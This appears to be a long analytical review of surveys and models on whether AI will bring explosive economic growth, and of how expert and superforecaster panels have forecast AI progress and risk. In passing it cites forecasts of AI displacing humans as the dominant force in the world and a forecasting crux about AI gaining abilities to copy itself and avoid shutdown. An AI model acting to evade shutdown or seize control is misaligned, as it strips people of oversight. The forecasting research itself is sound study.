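| Group | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 | Growth to 2050, rapid scenario | Chance of growth above 10% in 2050 | Same chance, rapid scenario |
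|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

These economists took AI into account. Eight of the nine forecasts from governments, banks and other bodies that Karger and colleagues used for comparison put growth to 2030 between 1.9% and 2.1%. The extra percentage point in the rapid scenario would make the US economy 25% larger by 2050. But the 3.5% growth in that scenario is less than an eighth of the 30% that defines explosive growth, and Karger and colleagues write that no group forecast growth near that level.

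They didn't publish a probability for growth of 30%, because they cut the curves off at 10%. If the curves are right, the economists' combined probability can't be higher than 0.9%. But the curves are a poor guide to extreme outcomes, because participants gave only three numbers for each question: a middle forecast, a low one with a 10% chance of growth falling below it, and a high one with a 10% chance of growth exceeding it. If an economist's middle forecast is 3.5% and the high one is 7%, a bell curve through those numbers gives growth above 10% a chance of less than 1%, and growth above 30% almost no chance. But the economist could give the same three numbers while thinking explosive growth has a 5% chance.

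The high forecasts are better evidence. In the rapid scenario, the economists' median high forecast for 2050 was 7%. So about half of them or more, after weighting, gave growth above 7% no more than a 10% chance, even assuming extremely capable AI. That group wouldn't count as supporters of explosive growth even if the threshold were 10%, at least for the years the survey covered. A boom that began and ended in the 2030s would fall between its two periods. AI experts were more open to explosive growth. Their median high forecast was 9.3%, and some expected growth well above 10%.

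### Why capable AI might not mean fast growth

When economists explained their forecasts, they most often mentioned slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. Economists also cited ageing populations, falling immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

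Participants with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all of this. Some thought US GDP might no longer be a useful measure in such a different world.

The argument about slow adoption is more convincing for 2030 than for 2050. In the rapid scenario, by the late 2040s businesses would have had at least 15 years to adopt AI that outperforms people at most tasks. AI in this scenario could also do much of the work of reorganising a business, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them. But AI couldn't make voters accept new power lines or patients trust a robot surgeon. So a delay of several decades is possible, but past technologies don't show that it is likely.

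So far the economists' caution fits the data. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the US Federal Reserve Board (2026), reports a steep rise in investment in data centres but only small effects on aggregate productivity growth. Most of the analysis dates from June. The finding is only weak evidence against forecasts of explosive growth after AI automates research, because those forecasts don't imply a large effect today.

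### Do economists disagree about AI or about economics?

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about future growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variance in economists' growth forecasts, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are.

About 84% of the variance in economists' forecasts for growth to 2030 came from their uncertainty about their own forecasts. Another 16.1% came from disagreement between economists about how fast the economy would grow given the same AI scenario, and only 0.3% came from disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario was. The two kinds of disagreement accounted for similar shares for 2050, at 19.4% and 0.3%.

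This doesn't fully refute Cunningham, who could still be right about why economists disagree with people at AI companies. Suppose an economist thinks rapid AI progress would add one percentage point to growth. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 7% to 20% would then raise the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. Disagreement about AI progress has little effect on this group's growth forecasts because most members think even rapid progress would have a modest effect. For someone who expects rapid progress to bring 30% growth, the same change in probability would add more than three points.

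The calculation also combined the slow and moderate scenarios, so if one economist expected slow progress and another moderate, the resulting gap between their forecasts was counted as a disagreement about economics. This probably wouldn't change the result much, because the economists' median growth forecasts for those two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart.

### Objections to the survey

Karger and colleagues raise several objections to their own survey. The survey website prominently displayed past growth rates, which may have pulled forecasts towards them. The rapid scenario had no upper limit, so one person could picture AI slightly better than people and another could picture AI far better. It also combined robots with software, although one could advance much faster than the other. Karger and colleagues reply that people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same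 way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. They therefore think different interpretations had a limited effect, but accept that the sample may have missed people with the most extreme views about AI.

A linguist who trusted the survey's mathematics criticised its scenarios and wording in *Groupthink*, a blog post drafted with AI assistance. The linguist thought all three scenarios were too optimistic, and that an AI able to review literature like a graduate student would be moderate progress, not slow. AI's progress since then has weakened this objection. A better complaint is that participants often had to predict what a panel of experts would conclude, which is hard for members of the public without training in forecasting. This makes the public's answers less trustworthy but hardly affects the economists' answers.

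A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that 14% was too low for the rapid scenario. The reader argued that economists imagine AI speeding up existing workplaces, while the larger change will come from warehouses and factories designed without people in mind. This can't explain all of the economists' caution, because they forecast modest growth even when they assumed the rapid scenario, but it does challenge their reliance on past technologies.

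The date of the survey might matter too, because AI has advanced quickly since February. In February, people in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate forecasting project, gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities, but their economic forecasts were much the same. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*, reports a survey from last spring in which about 80% of economists, and about 80% of AI experts and superforecasters, expected the world to change little between 2026 and the end of 2030.

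### Polls of prominent economists

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls panels of well-known economists in the United States and Europe. In late 2025 it asked whether AI would lead to "a substantial increase" in the growth of real income per person over the next ten years. According to the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, 46% of the US panel agreed or strongly agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed, with answers weighted by each economist's confidence. The European results were almost the same, at 44%, 50% and 6%.

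Supporters outnumber sceptics by almost six to one, but the statement they support is far weaker than a forecast of explosive growth. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, agreed with it, explaining that he thought AI was more likely than not to raise productivity growth by at least half a percentage point. Acemoglu disagreed, saying that applications capable of a large effect didn't exist yet and that complex organisations would take time to adopt them.

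A Clark Center poll from February 2026 provides indirect evidence of economists' growth expectations. According to the investment newsletter *Divergent*, nearly 60% of economists said AI would likely have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, which is the inflation-adjusted rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Explosive growth should raise this rate a great deal, because people who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save, and companies have more reason to borrow and build. Economists who expect almost no change in the rate therefore presumably don't expect explosive growth.

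In the newest poll, reported in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), macroeconomists surveyed on 30 November expected growth to continue in the near term and saw little risk of a recession soon. They thought a collapse in AI-related spending was the most likely cause of the next recession. That is a forecast about investment, and someone who expects explosive growth in the 2030s could agree with it.

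Economists can be very optimistic about AI and still reject explosive growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that the explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening and will continue. But they consider growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4% to 5% is a much more reasonable baseline. They contrast this with forecasts from people at AI companies, such as Amodei's suggestion that AI could push growth to 10% or 15% a year. Moll and Imas accept much of what AI researchers believe about AI, so unfamiliarity with the technology can't explain their doubts about growth.

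### An equation for runaway growth

Growth theorists can reach very different conclusions. Karger and colleagues cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. They also cite a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year once AI can do most jobs. The two figures are based on very different levels of AI capability and adoption.

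The basic argument for runaway growth uses Ord's equation, with the exponent r split into two parts. If A is the level of technology and AI systems do all the research, then

dA/dt = c·A^(p+q)

The constant c sets the initial pace, p measures how much past ideas help or hinder new ones, and q is the return to research effort. If p is below 1, each 1% improvement is harder to find than the last. If q is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles progress.

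With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent would be p alone. AI adds q because it makes research effort rise in proportion to A, so an improvement in A helps through both the stock of ideas and additional researchers. Growth accelerates without limit if p + q is greater than 1.

Small differences in p and q have large effects. Suppose the first doubling of A takes a year and p is 0.5. If q is 0.7, p + q is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take just under six years, and A becomes infinite before the end of the eighth year. If q is 0.3, p + q is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. Ten doublings then take about 20 years, and the eleventh takes another four.

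In reality, some limit would stop this, and the practical dispute is whether that would happen before or after enormous technological gains.

### Scarce computing power

AI research needs researchers to plan and interpret experiments, and computers to run them. If AI supplies a hundred times as many researchers but the number of computers stays the same, many of the researchers may have to wait for a computer.

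The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace another. The table shows how research effort changes when the number of researchers rises a hundredfold and computing power stays fixed, assuming the two start out equally important.

| Can researchers replace computing power? | σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Easily | 2 | 30 times |
| Moderately well | 1 | 10 times |
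| Poorly | 0.5 | 2 times |

When σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers can only double the effort. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) calculates how the condition for explosive growth depends on σ. If σ is above 1, growth still explodes when p + q is greater than 1. If σ is exactly 1, as in Cotra's calculation about Anthropic, only part of q counts. With the two inputs equally important, the total in the earlier example falls from 1.2 to 0.85, and growth slows down instead of exploding. If σ is below 1, extra researchers soon stop helping, so growth explodes only if p exceeds 1 by itself. If p were that high, a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

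They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. If the companies responded by buying much more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which would leave an intelligence explosion possible.

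But AI models also became much larger, so a realistic experiment needed more computing power. Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments on models close in size to the newest ones. By this measure, the cost of experiments rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

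It is hard to choose between these answers. There were only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power they used for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the proportion has changed. The first estimate rests on better data, but if its method were right, taking the size of training runs into account shouldn't have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely. So a reader who was unsure whether computing power would prevent an explosion has little reason to be much surer now.

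### Tasks that resist automation

Work that AI can't do is another bottleneck. If AI made nine-tenths of a research project instantaneous, but people still needed as long as before for the last tenth, the project would go only ten times faster. For research to keep accelerating, AI has to take over more and more of the remaining work.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, built this into a model of AI research with a fixed number of computers and human researchers. In the model, an intelligence explosion requires two kinds of progress. AI has to become capable of a larger share of research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will slow down the research as a whole. It also has to become more efficient, doing more research with the same computing power, because companies would otherwise have to spread the same computers over more and more tasks.

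Tadepalli estimated how many times capability and efficiency each double when the total amount of research doubles. An explosion requires both numbers to be above 1. The estimate was 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion happened in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which allowed for the uncertainty in each input.

The model leaves out computing power for experiments, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. Including it could only make an explosion harder, so the 49% figure isn't quite a forecast. The result is more useful for showing that better data on efficiency progress would help. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth, and existing estimates of that progress differ by a factor of ten.

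### From AI research to the whole economy

These two models cover only AI research, so they can't be used to rebut economists who expect very capable AI but modest growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), models two feedback loops in the wider economy. In the first, several research sectors benefit from each other's discoveries. For example, better software might help to design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. In the second, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

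So no single sector needs to be capable of explosive growth on its own. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues found that this result held despite bottlenecks, as long as AI took over tasks fast enough.

The six-year figure depends on software research already being fully automated and AI quickly taking over other work. Many of the surveyed economists would object to the second assumption, because they expect businesses and regulators to slow AI down. The model shows that explosive growth can follow from fairly ordinary assumptions about research, but nobody can use it to calculate how long a hospital or a planning office will take to change.

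In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed similar theories. As Karger and colleagues summarise them, growth could become faster than exponential if AI automated both production and research, since machines would then produce more machines as well as better ideas. Economists normally assume that the workforce grows slowly however much companies invest. If machines can do nearly everything workers do, companies can build more machines instead of hiring, and slow workforce growth no longer limits economic growth.

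In 2024, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu gave it roughly even odds by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. The pair accepted that regulation, physical limits or the difficulty of making AI do what people want could prevent it. If such AI is 80% likely this century, as Besiroglu once estimated, the overall probability is about 40%. That is very high compared with the economists' survey, but it is below one half and covers the whole period to 2100.

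### Better experts or a selected group?

There is a good case for giving the modellers extra weight, because they have to write down every assumption, so critics can find the one they reject. They have also studied the unusual case where machines replace researchers, whereas an economist who relies on the history of electricity is drawing on a case where people still did all the thinking.

But knowledge of growth theory can't fully explain the difference, because most of the 69 economists in the survey had published on growth or technological change, and their median forecast for the rapid scenario was still only 3.5%. Modellers and survey participants seem to disagree mainly about whether adoption, regulation and scarce resources will be the main influences on growth. Expertise in building models gives no obvious advantage in judging that.

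The modellers are also a small and closely connected group. Korinek co-wrote both the review with Trammell and the paper with Davidson and Halperin. Whitfill and Wu thank Halperin and Trammell for their feedback, and Tadepalli thanks Wu, Davidson and Trammell. This feedback probably improved the papers, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of unconnected researchers. People who think explosive growth is absurd are also unlikely to model it, so the papers probably underrepresent their view.

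But self-selection doesn't seem to have produced a group of committed believers. Whitfill and Wu published two estimates, one that would rule out most explosions and one that would allow them. Tadepalli's simulations came out almost exactly even. In 2021 Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at at least 10%, and gave a higher minimum for a severe slowdown. Researchers who wanted to promote the idea would probably have reported more confident results. Their work is good evidence that economists shouldn't dismiss explosive growth as impossible, but it is far from a forecast that it will happen soon.

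Halperin and Trammell also co-wrote the survey with Karger, so the two groups are in contact. The groups could ask the modellers to forecast US growth in the rapid scenario, and ask the surveyed economists for their own values of p, q and σ and how many years they expect adoption to take. If most economists accepted values that imply runaway growth and relied entirely on slow adoption to prevent it, the dispute would be about how much businesses and governments will slow adoption. If they rejected those values, the dispute would be about research, and better data on efficiency and computing power could change people's minds.

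## Forecasting panels and how their predictions have fared

Few of the economists and AI researchers who answer surveys about the future have a measured record as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers also surveyed the economists, asks panels of specialists and superforecasters questions with deadlines so that it can score their answers later. In the first scored results, both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve, superforecasters by more. Nobody has yet scored a forecast of explosive growth.

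### Four months of argument

The institute's largest contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began in the summer of 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), it had 169 participants: 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. They forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change. They could win money for persuading other participants, predicting near-term events correctly, and guessing what the others would say.

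The organisers hoped that specialists' knowledge and superforecasters' judgement would combine into one good set of numbers. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had changed the other's views much. Specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, gives the experts' probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 as 3% and the superforecasters' as 0.4%. (The tournament counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction.)

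The two groups agreed well on questions with a clear record to extrapolate, such as global warming. They also mostly agreed that AGI would arrive by 2100. When the organisers later asked them to assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters raised their median probability of extinction only from 0.38% to 1%. So they mainly doubted that AGI would have such extreme consequences. People who expect HLMI but reject a strong singularity also disagree with believers about the consequences of advanced AI, although extinction and a strong singularity are different events.

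Participants on both sides complained about who had been included. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought the organisers had chosen experts for their respectable publications on some catastrophic risk, and had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a more sceptical participant complained that most of the people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially. Another wrote that the organisers had apparently counted him as a superforecaster when he wasn't one, and that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. A biology expert who had little to contribute on AI went along with everyone else's predictions.

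These are a few anecdotes, and each participant saw only a small part of the tournament. But if they are typical, the failure to converge is weaker evidence of deep disagreement than it seems, because many participants never debated the question. Some of the "expert" forecasts on AI were also copied from other people.

### Looking for the source of the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and one subject. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of work by 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned participants were all specialists, and the organisers found them through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Recruiting this way is reasonable for finding people who can defend the concerned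 view, but poor for sampling AI experts.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates gave a reason from outside the project, which was that policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to the risk after GPT-4 came out.

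Participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their views as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, participants expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The near-term economic effects of AI and many measures of its abilities were not strong cruxes.

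Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. A reader objected that the question was ambiguous, since people might hand decisions to AI advisers that served them faithfully, but this ambiguity can hardly explain a gap of 405 years.

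The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The case for a strong singularity has several steps, so people who reason like these sceptics will probably doubt it until they see the later steps happen.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

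Since June 2025 the institute has put new questions to a standing panel about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the economists and about half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

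The four professions gave much the same forecasts. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of professions and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, when chance alone would have produced about 20. For this panel's questions, it hardly matters whether an organiser counts economists or computer scientists as the experts. The comparison could easily miss a difference between staff at the five companies and everyone else, though, because they make up only a quarter of the industry members. Disagreement between individual experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

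The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, was about AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* explains that the organisers designed it around the idea that AI might cause an explosion in capabilities by improving AI. The published highlights cover things that such an explosion would affect, including coding scores, data centres and the market value of AI companies per employee. The median expert expected this value to grow from $14.2 million to $32 million by the end of 2040, or a little over 5% a year. Anyone expecting an intelligence explosion before then would probably have given a much higher figure, although companies could also become more valuable by hiring more people, without raising their value per employee.

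The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, included forecasts of when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

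"AGI by 2050" is a conditional forecast, so it doesn't mean an even chance of AGI by that year. Multiplying the two figures gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

In the same wave, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. A strong singularity before 2040 would surely put AI at level 9 or 10. On average, experts gave those two levels a combined probability of 35%, and superforecasters 31.5%. Those figures also include slower changes as large as the one agriculture brought, so the average probability of a strong singularity by 2040 should be lower.

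Panellists had answered this question nine months earlier. Among those who answered both times, experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups. Nine months of AI progress noticeably changed superforecasters' views, which had barely shifted after months of argument in 2022 and 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results of the tenth wave, conducted in June and July 2026. The median expert thought that rapid AI progress by 2030 would bring growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050. That is more than double the recent rate and somewhat higher than the surveyed economists' forecast for the United States, but only a sixth of the 30% threshold for explosive growth. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten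 chance to growth of at least 10% in this scenario, and so wouldn't count as expecting explosive growth that year even if the threshold were 10%.

The experts who made these modest growth forecasts also see a risk of catastrophe from AI. In the ninth wave, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow.

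### A share of votes reported as a probability

In the first wave, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, much like those in the economists' survey. The institute asked them what percentage of the panel would *choose* each scenario at the end of 2030. It reported the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out this discrepancy in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025).

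The probability of an outcome and the share of a panel that will choose it can be very different numbers. A pollster may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share, weighted by those chances, is 30%, but the most likely share is 10%. The blogger titotal explained that the best answer depends on the scoring rule. The institute's rule penalises the square of the error, so this expert should answer 30%, even though they believe the chance of rapid progress is 25%. Under a rule that penalised the plain size of the error, the best answer would be 10%.

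Probably few panellists worked this out. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread it. No one can now tell which panellists made the same mistake and which answered the question as written. If most misread it as he did and gave a probability, the original report was right by accident. If most answered it as written, the 23% is a prediction about votes.

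The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers had a sensible reason for asking about votes. They can count the votes in 2030 and score the forecasts, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. They could also ask for the probability of the scenario alongside the expected vote, as titotal suggested. The Wave 8 question about AGI also depends on what the panel will think, but it asks for a probability, so it avoids most of the confusion.

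Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that could load a dishwasher. With no option for stagnation, the scenarios might have nudged people towards faster forecasts. One of the report's authors replied that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The objection is now much weaker for software, though it has weakened less for robots.

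### Odds and percentages

The form of an answer can matter even more than the wording of the question. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the institute in which members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among people asked for a percentage, which is 750,000 times as high as the median of 1 in 15 million among people asked to answer in the form "1 in X".

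The odds version also showed people the odds of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning, which may have lowered their answers. The percentage version may have raised answers, since people mostly see percentages between 5 and 95 in everyday life, and 1% can feel like the smallest answer available. Either way, much of the public evidently had no settled opinion about the number.

Superforecasters and specialists have more practice with probabilities and have usually thought about the subject before, so the effect on them is probably much smaller. But the result is a good reason not to read much into differences between small probabilities. Counting the people who give estimates above 10% is safer than averaging everyone's estimates, because someone who might answer either 5% or 1 in 15 million is below 10% both times. An average of such answers would depend almost entirely on how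 the question was presented.

### Faster AI without a changed world

The *International AI Safety Report* took its estimates of a threefold speed-up from a 2025 pilot study by METR and the institute. In the study, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted progress in "effective compute", which combines larger computing budgets with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. To count, the speed-up had to happen within a two-year period before 2029.

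The gap between the experts' 20% and the superforecasters' 8% almost disappeared when participants assumed that AI could outperform human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians then became 20.5% and 18%. So most of the disagreement about acceleration was over whether AI would become that good at research. Participants would have learned little from success at day-long research tasks, because many already expected it by 2027.

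The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about what would happen outside AI. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling within a year, one of the few outcomes any of these panels considered that resembles explosive growth. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration in AI, but a gap remained. Superforecasters cited physical barriers and human intervention, much as the surveyed economists cited slow adoption.

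There were so few participants that replacing two or three of them could have changed any of these medians. All the experts had some experience of forecasting AI trends, but only one had a doctorate in computer science, and METR warns that they don't represent AI specialists in general.

### How the AI forecasts turned out

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

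| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts gave each of the four outcomes at least twice the probability that superforecasters did, though both groups put all four below 50%. Superforecasters' skepticism about recent progress may explain part of the gap. McCluskey recalled that in 2022 many of them suspected it was the same kind of hype that had preceded earlier disappointments.

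Across all 38 questions, however, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster change than superforecasters did, which turned out to be right for AI but too optimistic for climate technology. In 2024 direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the median forecasts had been 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also stayed more expensive than either group expected, and the experts' forecasts were further off.

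Neither group's members beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median forecasts didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

The newer panel has repeated the mistake. In the fourth wave, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, and would not reach 33% until the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years early. The miss is smaller than it sounds, because the section had only 15 problems and a forecast of 14% amounts to about two of them. One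 reader noted that GPT-5.2 had solved five, while earlier models had each solved one, and three different problems between them.

The panel's forecasts for longer tasks became outdated almost as quickly. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. When the eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged. Within 18 days, AI had made most of the progress that the panel expected in eight months. Anthropic and its rivals have released stronger models since, so the year-end forecast is almost certainly too low. On this question, superforecasters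 expected faster progress than experts did, giving an even chance of eight-hour tasks by 2028 rather than 2030.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025 on the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven famous mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026.

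The experts evidently expected a much longer wait, though a 60% forecast isn't wrong when the event happens. If the chance had been the same every year, 60% by the end of 2040 would imply about 6% a year, and about 7% for the first fourteen months. Most experts probably thought the event was more likely in later years, which would make the early figure lower. Even an expert at the edge of the most optimistic quarter, who gave 81% by 2040, would have implied only about 12% for those fourteen months.

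One surprise can't show how well a panel forecasts in general, since events with a 7% chance sometimes happen. But this surprise fits the pattern of the benchmarks, and it involved a problem that mathematicians chose long before language models existed, so developers can't have designed the test to make their products look good.

### Forecasts for 2025

People who expected rapid progress made much more accurate forecasts of benchmark results over a single year. Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the publication AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. Most had some experience of AI, but usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters thought it had more than a 10% chance of leading to something as bad as human extinction. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, so they don't represent any profession.

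| Measure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
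| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right, with two close to exact, one too high and two too low. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were as accurate as those who expected it sooner, and if anything slightly more so, so the results don't suggest that people who expect HLMI soon understand AI better. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect high benchmark scores and still think that scores are a poor guide to when AI will replace workers. People who forecast next year's scores correctly may therefore disagree widely about the next decade.

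The respondents were furthest off on revenue, which grew 4.8-fold in a year, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Although they were enthusiastic about AI, the respondents underestimated how much customers would pay for it and overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

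### From capability to growth

Sceptics whose forecasts of AI's abilities keep coming out too low should expect more capable AI sooner. Whether they should also expect explosive growth depends on what they think capable AI would do to the economy, and benchmark scores don't test that.

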